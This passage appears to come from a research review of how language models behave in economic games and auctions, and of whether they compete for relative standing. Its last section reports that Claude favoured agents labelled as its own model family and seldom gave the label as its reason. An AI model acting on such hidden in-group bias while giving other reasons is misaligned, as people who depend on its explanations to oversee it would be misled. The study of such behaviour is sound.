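Greed doesn't explain o1's behavior well either, because o1 gave away 42 percent of its points on average in the dictator game. A player that gives away half has a β of at least 0.5. When m = 0.5, a player with a β above 0.5 contributes if it expects the others to contribute and may withhold if it doesn't. o1 may have been wary of being exploited. In Li and Shirado's ten-round games with groups of four, o1 contributed more over time when it was grouped with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o contributed less. o1 was earning more than GPT-4o in these groups, so it would have had no reason to contribute more if it were trying to protect its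 lead.

A dislike of selfish behavior, combined with low expectations of other players, explains the choices of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking better than a wish to finish ahead. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed, and it punished in most runs of both games, which looks competitive. But it also gave away 28 percent of its points as a dictator, and a player with a positive γ would have kept them all. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking has a similar profile and gave away 30 percent.

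The difference between the two punishment games also counts against position as the motive. In both games, the model gives up 6 points to remove 30 from the target, which improves its gap with the target by 24. If the model compared itself with both of the other players in the third-party game, it would need a γ above 0.67 to punish there, compared with 0.25 in the second-party game. Punishing wouldn't improve its rank either, since it would still trail the target, by 94 points to 100 instead of 100 to 130. Yet GPT-4o punished 98 times on someone else's behalf and 13 times on its own behalf, and o1 did so 59 and 4 times respectively. The models probably treated taking somebody's points as a worse offence than failing to share.

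*neuralFOMO* called Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 rigid competitors because they gave up a point to finish ahead. In these games, however, Claude contributed almost every time, and DeepSeek-V3 gave away 49 percent of its points as a dictator. Neither choice is consistent with a positive γ. Inequality aversion could explain both of Claude's results if Claude's α is above 1, but it can't explain both of DeepSeek-V3's. The lowest offer DeepSeek-V3 would accept in the ultimatum game averaged 10 percent, which implies an α of only about 0.13. The competitive instructions in *neuralFOMO* may explain more of the difference than any stable preference does.

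In another experiment, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason step by step before choosing, and its contribution rate fell from 96 percent to 33 percent with 15 reasoning steps. In one example, the model's list of steps ended with a reminder to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, which suggests concern about its own payoff rather than its rank. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again cut contributions by 58 percent.

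They also report that groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points over ten rounds, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. These figures appear to be each group's total gain over its starting points. Each contribution of 100 adds 100 to the group's total, and a group could make at most 40, so the figures correspond to contribution rates of 98 and 18.5 percent. The totals show how much low cooperation reduced a group's earnings, but they add no separate evidence about o1's preferences.

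### Punishing unfairness as a bystander

*Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that separates fairness from position more clearly. It compared 4,068 model agents, based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with 1,159 adults across 796,100 decisions. One player divided 30 points with another, either equally or in its own favour, by as much as 20 to 10. A bystander with 10 points could then pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's payoff to zero.

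The bystander always started behind the divider and always finished ahead if it punished. Its incentive to punish was almost the same after an equal split as after a split of 16 and 14. When punishing cost 5 points, it required a γ above 0.5 after the equal split and above 0.45 after the slightly unequal one. A competitive bystander should therefore have treated the two splits almost identically, and so should an envious one, since it was behind the divider in both cases.

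The models instead accepted equal splits but punished slightly unequal ones about as often as splits of 20 and 10. This is strong evidence that they were following a fairness rule. A γ large enough to explain punishment at the highest price would also have made them punish equal splits at nearly every price.

The models punished more often than people and were generally less sensitive to the price of punishing. As the price rose, people punished less, but GPT-3.5 Turbo punished more. Wu and colleagues suggest that models may apply the rule rigidly because they have no real stakes. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to the price than the other two models but less sensitive than people.

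*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) found a similar pattern in a similar game. GPT models punished unfair splits and left fair ones alone, and DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair splits at nearly any price. Qwen-2.5 punished little, whatever the split or the price, so not all models follow the fairness rule.

Two features of the *Outraged AI* experiment probably affected how often its models punished. Each agent received a persona copied from a human participant, including that person's scores for sensitivity to injustice and social value orientation. The agents also rated their emotions before deciding. When Wu and colleagues removed the emotion ratings, both people and models punished less, and the drop was larger in three of the four models than in people. The rates may not carry over to a plain prompt. But neither feature gives a competitive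 player a reason to treat equal and nearly equal splits so differently.

The most useful test for competitiveness is whether the bystander punishes an equal split when punishing costs nothing. Doing so enforces no obvious norm and moves the bystander from 5 points behind the divider to 10 ahead. Any player with a positive γ who compares itself with the divider should punish. Wu and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could calculate the punishment rate for this case separately.

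### Rewards and antisocial punishment

Models that can both reward and punish other players reward more often than they punish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each agent first chose whether to join a subgroup whose members could spend 1 point to either give another member 1 point or take 3 away. People in the original version of this experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. The models' ratio of punishments to rewards ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

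Giving a reward is a poor move for a competitive player, because the giver loses a point and the recipient ends up 2 points further ahead or less far behind. Agents also received new identification numbers every round, so they couldn't build a relationship with a particular partner. The ratios don't show how often a model used either option, but a model that mostly rewards is not trying to widen its lead.

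Free-riding was common among some reasoning models. On average, o1-mini contributed 5.4 of its 20 points, while Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7. In its explanations, o1-mini wrote about maximizing its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted such explanations into 15 kinds, but none was a wish to earn more than the other players, so we can't tell from their counts how often models gave that reason.

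They also varied the price and effect of punishment for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and each model's general pattern of cooperation or free-riding persisted. The important result for testing positional preference would be how often each model punished free riders, and how often it punished contributors, at each price.

Punishing contributors is called antisocial punishment. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found in 2008 that its frequency varied greatly between human societies. It is often retaliation by free riders against the contributors they think punished them. It can also be competitive, since a free rider who spends 1 point to remove 3 from a contributor extends its lead.

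*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* is the only study of language models found to report heavier punishment of agents who contributed more. Groups of four Qwen 2.5 agents played at m = 0.4, and each agent could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another. In three of the six model sizes, punishment received rose with each extra token contributed, by 0.62 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.54 in the 7-billion model and 0.41 in the 14-billion model. The 0.5-billion and 3-billion models showed almost no relationship, and the 32-billion model punished low contributors more.

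Retaliation doesn't explain this, because agents who had just been punished were hardly more likely to punish others in the next round. In the 1.5-billion and 14-billion models, the pattern was already present in round 1, before anyone had been punished. (In the 7-billion model, round 1 went the other way.)

Competitiveness is not a good explanation either. Removing 3 points from a contributor improves the punisher's gap by as much as removing 3 from a free rider, so a player with a fixed γ has no reason to prefer either target. An envious player would punish the free riders, who are ahead. A simpler possibility is that small models misread the task. The prompt lists each member's contribution, and the model must then assign each member a number from 0 to 10. A small model might mistake this number for a rating and give the highest contributors the highest numbers.

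The results also changed considerably with the wording, and the software recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment. A clearer test would use two players, tell one that the other has contributed more and has fewer points, and ask whether it wants to spend 1 point to remove 3 from the other player. The tester could then let the same player spend 1 point to give the other player 3. A model that had confused punishment with reward would probably accept both offers, but a competitive one would accept only the first.

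## Contests and auctions: reading overbidding

In a contest, players who care about the payoff gap spend more to win the same prize than players who care only about their own payoff. People in contest experiments also tend to spend more than theory predicts for players who care only about money, which economists call overbidding. Rivalry could explain this, but so could several other motives and ordinary mistakes.

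### How much players should spend

Economists call the usual version the Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. If two players spend x and y points on a prize worth V, the first wins with probability x/(x + y), and its average payoff is

V·x/(x + y) − x

One more point of spending raises the chance of winning by y/(x + y)². A player who cares only about its own payoff therefore keeps spending until V·y/(x + y)² equals 1. When both players do this, they spend the same amount, so the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1 and each spends V/4.

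A player who cares only about the gap gains twice as much from winning, because the prize goes to it and not to its rival. Each point of spending still costs it one point of gap. The condition becomes 2V·y/(x + y)² = 1, and each player spends V/2. For a player who weighs both, with gap weight γ, the condition is (1 + 2γ)·V·y/(x + y)² = 1 + γ, which gives

x = V(1 + 2γ) / (4(1 + γ))

The table applies this to a prize of 100. The last column shows how large the "joy of winning", a private reward for winning on top of the prize, would have to be for a player who does not care about the gap to spend the same amount.

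| γ | Each player spends | Each earns on average | Equivalent joy of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.67 | 35 | 15 | 40 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 66.7 |
| very large | close to 50 | close to 0 | close to 100 |

A tester can calculate the gap weight γ from spending x and prize V as γ = (4x − V)/(2V − 4x). No value of γ predicts spending above half the prize.

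Ultimatum offers depend heavily on what the proposer expects. Contests have the advantage that no belief about the rival, however mistaken, would lead a risk-neutral player who wants only points to spend more than a quarter of the prize. If the prize is worth V and the rival spends y, such a player does best by spending √(V·y) − y. This amount is largest when the rival spends V/4, and the player's best response is then also V/4, or 25 on a prize of 100.

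Spending of 35 still has at least four possible explanations, including a γ of 0.67. Another is a joy of winning worth 40 points, because a player with joy of winning w spends (V + w)/4. A third is envy, because the loser of a contest ends up far behind the winner. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, two identical players each spend V(1 + α − β)/(4 + 2(α − β)), so an α of 1.33 with a β of zero also gives 35.

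The fourth explanation is error. A player might guess that a third of the prize is about the right amount to spend, and that mistake would lower its earnings only slightly. If the rival spends 25, a player who spends 35 earns 23.3 points on average, compared with 25 points for spending 25.

### Versions that separate the explanations

A tester can change the contest so that these explanations predict different amounts. Telling the player that the other participant has already spent 25 points helps because the player then doesn't have to guess that amount. The table shows the best amount to spend on a prize of 100 in the standard contest and four variations.

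| What the player cares about | Standard contest | Prize shared in proportion to spending | Other player gets 100 whoever wins | No prize | 25 blank tickets, no other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| The payoff gap (γ = 0.67) | 34 | 34 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Not being behind (α = 0.8) | 34 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Beating someone (worth 40) | 34 | 25 | 34 | 7 | 25 |

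Splitting the prize in proportion to spending is the best test of a gap weight. Average payoffs are the same as when chance picks one winner, but a taste for gambling can't explain extra spending because the split involves no luck. An envious player stops at 25 because it is then level with the other player, so only a player who wants a lead spends more.

When the other player gets 100 points whoever wins, winning no longer lowers that player's score. A gap-seeking player then behaves like one that cares only about its own points, while a player that enjoys beating someone still overspends. In the contest with no prize, spending can't improve a player's points, either in total or relative to the other player's, so any spending suggests joy of winning or confusion.

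The last version replaces the other player with 25 blank tickets in a draw. A player that spends more than 25 here isn't trying to beat anyone, although it may prefer gambling or value winning draws. A confused player would probably overspend in all five versions.

### What people do

In *Contests with sequential moves*, Nelson and Ryvkin (2024) estimated people's joy of winning. In groups of three, 333 students at Florida State University competed for a prize of 240 points over 25 rounds. When all three players chose at once, the predicted spending was 53.3 points each if they cared only about money, but they spent an average of 79.9 in the last five rounds. If the prize is worth V points and winning itself is worth another w, the predicted spending is 2(V + w)/9. Spending of 79.9 therefore implies a w of about 120, or half the prize.

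In other groups, the players moved in turn and saw what earlier players had spent. If winning were worth an extra 120 points, then when three players moved one at a time, the first should have spent 129 and the last 60. First movers spent 60 and last movers spent 69. When one player moved first and the other two followed together, the first mover should have spent 135 but spent 80. Joy of winning therefore explains what last movers spent, but it predicts far more than first movers spent. Nelson and Ryvkin suggest that early movers did not account for how later movers would respond.

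A gap weight γ explains the spending no better. If each player compares itself with the average of the other two, even an enormous γ predicts spending of only 80 points each, which adds up to the prize's full value of 240. Over the 25 rounds, the groups that moved simultaneously spent more, at 84.9 points per player, or about 255 in total. To explain the last five rounds, γ would have to be in the hundreds. The students' ratings of their own competitiveness also had no systematic relationship with their spending.

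Evidence from other contests supports the same conclusion. In *Experimental Research on Contests*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) compare Tullock contests with all-pay auctions, where the highest spender wins for certain, and rank-order tournaments, where effort plus luck decides the winner. People usually overbid in Tullock contests and in all-pay auctions with more than two players, but not necessarily in tournaments or two-player all-pay auctions.

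A fixed γ predicts overbidding in all of them. In a two-player all-pay auction for 100 points, for example, a γ of 0.67 should raise the average bid from 50 to 70. Joy of winning has the same problem. Chowdhury and colleagues list several other proposed causes, including mistakes, slow learning and impulsiveness. Some of these may matter more when a lottery picks the winner, because players then get poor feedback on whether they spent too much.

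Alternating turns in an auction can push bids above the value of the prize even when neither player cares about beating the other. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people play 30 rounds of a live all-pay auction for 100 points. Suppose a player has bid 95 and the opponent 100. Conceding loses 95 points, while bidding 105 and winning loses only 5. A player who cares only about money has good reason to continue, and so does the opponent on the next turn. In 14.2 percent of pairs, the average closing price was higher than the prize.

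Their participants also raised their own bids when they were already winning. These raises made up more than half of what the typical participant added to the price. Each one reduces the bidder's payoff by 5 points and improves its position only if it makes the rival drop out.

Ferraz and Houf also separately varied who people played and what they were told about that opponent. Telling people that the opponent was or might be human raised the median price by 6.7 points, and telling them that it might be a machine trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points. A label can change both how much a player wants to win and what that player expects the opponent to do. In a test with a computer opponent, telling the player what the opponent has already spent keeps those expectations from affecting the result.

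### Spite in second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who cares only about its own payoff should bid exactly what the item is worth to it. Bidding more changes its payoff only when it wins the item for more than that value, and bidding less can make it miss a profitable purchase.

A spiteful bidder has a reason to bid more than the item is worth to it, because the losing bid can set the winner's price. Suppose the item is worth 20 to one bidder and 30 to another, who bids 30. If the first bidder bids 28 instead of 20, it still loses, but the winner's profit falls from 10 to 2. This costs the first bidder nothing unless it misjudges the other bid and wins.

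How far it should go depends on how likely it is to win by accident. Suppose two bidders have the same γ, and each one's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids

v + γ(100 − v)/(1 + 3γ)

At a γ of 0.67, a bidder with a value of 10 bids 30, one with a value of 40 bids about 53, and one with a value of 90 bids about 92. Bidders with low values overbid most because they expect to lose. Joy of winning would instead add the same amount to every bid, so a tester who finds overbidding should check whether it shrinks as the bidder's value rises.

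### How language models bid

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2026) compares five models with people in seven kinds of auction. The table shows the results for second-price auctions in which each bidder's value was independent of the others'. The second column gives the average difference between bid and value, as a percentage of the average value. The last column leaves out models' bids within 2 percent of value and people's bids at value.

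| Bidder | Average difference | Direction of the remaining bids |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 percent | about 92 percent too high |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 percent | 81 percent too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7 percent | about two thirds too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0 percent | all too low |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9 percent | 94 percent too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2 percent | only one such bid |

People mostly overbid, as expected if they are spiteful, while three of the four models that often bid something other than their value mostly underbid. The human figures are approximate because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from published summaries, but the difference in direction is too large for that imprecision to explain.

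Most of these models didn't reproduce the well-known human tendency to overbid when told to pursue profit, but this doesn't show that they lack a positional preference. Every bidder was told in the prompt that its top priority was to maximize its expected profit, so a model that followed instructions would have ignored the other bidders' payoffs whatever its preferences. The people in the original experiments also earned money according to their profits, and they still overbid.

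Underbidding does not show generosity towards the winner either. A negative γ would produce it, but a simpler explanation is a habit of bidding somewhat below value in every auction. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the best bid with three bidders is two thirds of value. A bidder who always bids 85 percent of its value would bid too high in first-price auctions and too low in second-price ones. This habit fits GPT-4o and Gemini, which show that pattern, but not most people, who overbid in both formats.

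The effect of wording supports this explanation. Shah and colleagues described the same second-price auction as a rising clock, where each bid was the price at which the bidder would drop out. The payoffs stayed the same, but GPT-4o's average underbid fell from 11.8 to 6.2 percent. If GPT-4o had been underbidding to help the winner, the new description should not have changed its bids.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model whose errors resemble spite, but they aren't consistent. Its average bid went from slightly too high to slightly too low under the clock description, and it mostly underbid when the bidders' values were related. A spiteful bidder would have wanted to raise the winner's price in all of these auctions.

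GPT-5-mini gave up a point to finish ahead in *neuralFOMO*, but here it bid almost exactly its value, perhaps because it was instructed to maximize profit.

A more direct auction test would leave out the profit instruction and measure how much profit the model gives up to reduce a rival's. Suppose the item is worth 20 to the model and 100 to a programmed rival, which is equally likely to bid 40 or 100. If the model bids 39, it always loses, so it earns nothing and the rival earns 61. If it bids 99, it wins half the time and pays the rival's bid of 40 for something worth 20, for an average loss of 10. The rival's average profit falls to 0.5. Giving up 10 points to take 60.5 from the rival is worthwhile for the model only if γ is above about 0.2.

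### The missing experiment

Contests have been tested less than the other two main game families, bargaining and public-goods games. Teo reviewed the literature and found no published comparison of language models and people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions, and called this the most useful gap to fill. Teo's follow-up, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used a number-guessing game and a public-goods game instead. As of December 2026, no published study appears to report how language models spend in a Tullock contest or a rank-order tournament.

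*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions. The models bid close to their values in second-price auctions. The paper combines the all-pay bids with those from other games in a competitiveness index, which ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38, and doesn't report them separately. The gap weight can't be estimated from this index, because a bid that is sensible in one auction is too high in another. The data are public, so anyone could check whether models playing against copies of themselves bid more than half the prize on average in the all-pay auction.

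Related games are less useful for telling relative from absolute payoff preferences. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields. In the standard version, unused troops are worth nothing, so players don't have to give up earnings to win.

*Cattle Trade* (2026), a benchmark of bidding and bargaining, gives a reason to be cautious about interpreting high bids as rivalry. In one auction, DeepSeek-V3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while everyone else passed. The model may have mistaken its own last bid for a competitor's, or expected someone to return. The paper notes that a single case can't settle which explanation is right.

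The missing experiment would start with the shared-prize contest, because luck plays no part in it and no one is declared the winner. The experiment should avoid the standard setup, since a model may remember the textbook answer, a quarter of the prize. With a prize of 1,000 points, the tester could tell the model that the other participant has already spent 40 points in half the runs and 640 in the other half.

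| What determines the model's spending | Other has spent 40 | Other has spent 640 |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 160 | 160 |
| The payoff gap (γ = 0.67) | about 197 | about 307 |
| Not being behind (α = 0.67) | 160 | about 307 |
| The remembered textbook answer | 250 | 250 |

The first column separates a wish for a bigger lead from envy, because a model that spends 160 there is already well ahead. The second column shows how strongly the model reacts to being behind. If it spends more than 160 in either case, the tester should replace the other participant with an equal number of points that belong to nobody. Rivalry is a plausible explanation only if the extra spending then disappears. In a partial precedent, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) had language models repeat a first-price auction against two computerised bidders.

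The tester should run every version with and without an instruction to maximize points, since the auction results can't show what the models would have done without that instruction. The comprehension check matters more here than in allocation choices, because the formula is harder to understand than a list of payoffs.

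## How wording and the identity of the opponent change the result

Describing an auction as a rising clock nearly halved GPT-4o's average underbid, although the payoffs were the same. Wording has larger effects in dictator games, where some models give away almost nothing when they advise a player and about half when they are the player. Results also depend on the information a model has about the other player, so a gap weight γ measured with one prompt and one opponent may not apply to a different prompt or opponent.

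### Advising a player and being one

The fullest evidence on wording comes from *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper on ten open-weight models. In its main game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, they split it as proposed, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. B's answer can never hurt A, so this is a dictator game presented as an ultimatum game.

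The prompt has three versions. In the first, the model helps Player A choose an offer. In the second, the model is Player A. In the third, the model divides the pot with the user. The table shows the offers that the researchers' regressions predict for a small pot when the model gives no explanation.

| Model | Advises Player A | Is Player A | Divides with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 percent | 45 percent | 46 percent |
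| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 percent | 44 percent | 16 percent |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 percent | 51 percent | 29 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 percent | 2 percent | 20 percent |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 percent | 44 percent | 36 percent |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 percent | 47 percent | 34 percent |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 percent | 49 percent | 49 percent |
| Phi 4 | 52 percent | 45 percent | 54 percent |
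| OLMo 2 | 53 percent | 54 percent | 51 percent |
| Gemma 3 | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |

Cook and colleagues conclude that the role a model takes on may strongly influence its behavior. But the adviser prompt also includes a reminder, missing from the other two prompts, that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible. Scout and the two Mistral Small models may have offered almost nothing because they were advising someone else or because the prompt stated a goal. A tester could separate these explanations by adding the reminder to the player prompt and removing it from the adviser prompt. Araujo and Uhlig also found that most of their models offered less as advisers, so the role may have some effect of its own.

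A model might be generous to the user just to please them. That would explain why Maverick gave the user 20 percent and Player B almost nothing, but not why both Mistral Small models did the opposite.

Some models also seem to have misread the game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by writing that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is a good reason in an ultimatum game, but it is irrelevant here because Phi 4 would have kept the whole pot if the other player had refused.

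A second game helps to identify models whose answers depend on the rules. In what Cook and colleagues call the pie game, Player A divides the pot and Player B chooses which part to take, so even a selfish Player A should divide it equally. Gemma 3 offered about half in this game and nothing in the dictator game, so it clearly responded to the change in rules. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 offered about half in both, which could reflect either a preference for equality or a tendency to answer 0.5.

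### What the estimated parameters mean

Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt function to the dictator offers. They use α for the dislike of being ahead and β for the dislike of being behind, which reverses the usual notation, and they report both as logarithms. The table gives their estimates as ordinary numbers in the usual notation, where α is envy (the dislike of being behind) and β is guilt (the dislike of being ahead). The last column gives the β that would fit the same offers equally well if α were zero.

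| Model | Guilt β | Envy α | Guilt β if envy is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.82 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.70 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.46 |

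Eight of the nine published guilt parameters are above 1. Taken literally, these values mean the models would throw away their own money to reduce their lead over the other player, which Fehr and Schmidt considered very implausible. The method probably produced these high estimates, because a dictator game can't measure guilt parameters precisely.

Suppose the pot is 1 and the dictator offers a share p. The Fehr–Schmidt value of the offer is

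½ + (½ − β)(1 − 2p) for offers up to half

½ − (½ + α)(2p − 1) for offers above half

The best offer is nothing if β is below 0.5 and half if β is above 0.5. No other offer is the single best one, so to explain an offer of 30 percent, Cook and colleagues add random noise to the value of every offer, with a parameter λ for its size. This noise accounts for much of the predicted behavior. If the possible offers run from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, the values fitted to Phi 4 predict an even split in only about 42 percent of its answers, although an even split is the offer it supposedly prefers.

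The estimates can't separate the size of the noise from the strength of the preferences, because the predicted probabilities depend only on (β − ½)/λ and (α + ½)/λ, and two ratios can't determine three parameters. For Phi 4, a β of 1.48, an α of 1.82 and a λ of 0.31 give the same predictions as a β of 0.71, an α of zero and a λ of 0.07. Cook and colleagues report fairly small standard errors for most models, but these may only mean that their software stopped at a similar point each time. They also conclude from the small λ that the preferences explain the offers well, which doesn't follow if other values of λ fit equally well.

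The offers show whether β is above or below 0.5, provided the model understood the game. Envy (α) is harder to measure because even a player with no envy loses money by offering more than half. The only evidence about α is therefore how rarely the model makes such offers by mistake. OLMo 2 has the lowest estimated envy, probably because its offers were most often slightly above half.

For comparison, Cook and colleagues cite Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi's meta-analysis of human experiments. Converted from logarithms, the human values are 0.42 for their α and 0.49 for their β. Most economists use α for being behind, so the two values are matched to the wrong parameters unless Cook and colleagues swapped the symbols, which they don't mention. A mix-up would change little, because the values are close and any β above 0.5 exceeds both. Most of these models therefore seem to dislike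 being ahead more than the average person does, though by an unknown amount. The offers don't show that the models are also more envious than people, since an envy parameter of zero fits the offers equally well.

This method also couldn't have found a competitive model, because a player that enjoys being ahead has a negative β, and a negative number has no logarithm. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so the researchers couldn't estimate its parameters. Its β could be anything below 0.5, including a negative value.

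### Disguising the game

Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as an everyday transaction. In the currency-trading version, a trader can sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer declines, the trader closes the position at its full market value. The discount corresponds to the offer in the dictator game, so a trader who wants to make the most money should set it at zero.

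This disguise most often led models to the selfish answer, and both Llama 4 models' answers fell to zero. Other disguises had mixed effects. The table compares the adviser version of the plain game with two disguised versions, one about a traveler selling yen to an acquaintance and one about a landlord deciding whether to lower the rent.

| Model | Plain game | Yen | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53 percent | 39 percent | 22 percent |
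| Phi 4 | 52 percent | 53 percent | 16 percent |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 percent | 16 percent | 23 percent |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 percent | 13 percent | 26 percent |
| Gemma 3 | 0 percent | 0 percent | 13 percent |

Phi 4 gave away as much in the yen version as in the plain game. Gemma 3 became more generous as a landlord, perhaps because landlords sometimes offer modest discounts.

The researchers read the models' reasoning and concluded that the disguises lead models away from what they know about dictator games. They also suggest that the disguises work partly by increasing social distance, since people give less to strangers. This second explanation seems less plausible, because calling the yen buyer a best friend instead of an acquaintance made no reliable difference for any of the five models.

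The trading prompt also leaves out the other player's payoff. It states only what the buyer pays, while the plain prompt states how much Player B receives. The model has to work out that a discount is a gain for the buyer, and if it doesn't, it can weigh only its own payoff. The tester could add the buyer's gain to the prompt and see whether the discounts return.

An offer of zero fits both greed and competitiveness, so the disguise doesn't reveal a hidden wish to win. Testing for one would require a choice in the trading story where the two motives conflict. For example, a trader could choose between a contract that earns it $500 and a rival desk $700, and one that earns it $400 and the rival $200. The trader should take the second only if its γ is above 0.25, the same threshold as for the original choice in points.

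### Control vectors and personas

Besides changing the prompt, Cook and colleagues changed the models' internal activity directly. They wrote pairs of trading prompts that differed by a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and measured the difference in the model's activations. They then added this difference, called a control vector, to the activations at various strengths while the model played.

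Steering towards the rational end moved dictator offers towards zero, and steering the other way moved them towards half. The vector came from the trading game but also changed offers considerably in the plain dictator game. Even Gemma 3 offered an equal split at extreme steering strengths.

This vector runs from fairness to self-interest, so it can't show whether a model favors a lead for its own sake. A vector that contrasts "earn as much as you can" with "earn more than the other player" would be better for that. The tester would then apply it to choices in which taking the lead means earning fewer points.

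Personas had much less effect. The researchers gave seven models 60 fictional American profiles, with details such as age, occupation and home city, and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The persona explained around two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6 percent in any other model's. Adding a persona raised Gemma 3's usual offer above zero, and its offers also depended on whether the persona appeared in the system prompt or the user's message.

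The other models mostly kept their offers the same but changed their explanations. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant named Kathleen, offered 45 percent and described this as consistent with its professional values. Unlike personas that state social values, these profiles gave no instruction about how to treat other people's payoffs.

Wording also changed estimates of patience. The researchers described the same problem as either a job search or the sale of a financial asset. The job version raised Mistral Small 3.1's estimated discount factor, the weight it gives the next period's income, by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered Phi 4's by 0.38.

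### When the other player is another model

Many models offer more to a person than to an AI in ultimatum games, but they also treat some AIs better than others. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether models act as though another model's welfare matters for its own sake. They tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven realistic work settings.

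The setting closest to an economic game is a shared computing cluster. One agent has just enough time to run six 18-minute jobs before a deadline. A second agent arrives with six jobs of about 3 minutes each and won't finish any of them unless the first agent gives up a slot. The only instruction in the prompt is to act "as the situation calls for", with no mention of winning, sharing or opponents.

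One 18-minute slot is about long enough for all six of the second agent's jobs. If each finished job counts as a point, giving up one slot changes the score from 6 and 0 to as much as 5 and 6. A player who cares about the payoff gap would make this trade only if γ is below about −0.14, so giving up a slot is good evidence against competitiveness. It is weaker evidence of great generosity, because the trade nearly doubles the pair's total. An inequality-averse player would also make it if 6β − α is above 1, which requires only a β above 0.25 when α is 0.5.

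Claude gave up 18.7 percent of its jobs on average, or slightly more than one of the six. It gave up the most, 22.5 percent, when the second agent was another Claude or a Gemini model, and the least, 8.8 percent, when the second agent was Grok. GPT-5.5 also gave Grok the least, at 14.9 percent, and gave another GPT-5.5 the most, at 28.3 percent. Each pairing had only about 20 runs, so small differences mean little.

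Grok gave up the most jobs of the five models, but it almost never comforted another agent in the settings that measured this. Claude was comparatively generous with comfort and less so with resources, and GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern. Cassel and colleagues average these kinds of behavior into one score, which is 38 percent for Claude and between 27 and 32 percent for the others. A model can send a kind message without giving up any computing slots, so this score is a poor guide to how a model would trade its own points against a rival's.

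Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models from their own family, while Grok treated other Grok models worse than it treated the rest. Across settings, Claude showed regard for Claude models 48 percent of the time and for the other four companies' models 36 percent of the time. In a resource allocation setting, the researchers tested the other agent's name separately from its behavior and found that the name had a clear effect but the model behind it had no significant effect. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 51 percent of the time when the prompt called it Opus 4.8, but gave them to Opus 4.8 only 15 percent of the time when the prompt called it GPT-5.5.

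Claude rarely gave the label as its reason. When it shared with an agent labeled Claude, it usually wrote about efficiency, and when it refused an agent with another label, it usually wrote about focusing on its own task. Across the settings, it admitted that a shared identity influenced it in about 10 percent of the transcripts and didn't mention the other agent's identity in about 71 percent. A tester therefore can't rule out an effect of the label by reading the model's explanations.

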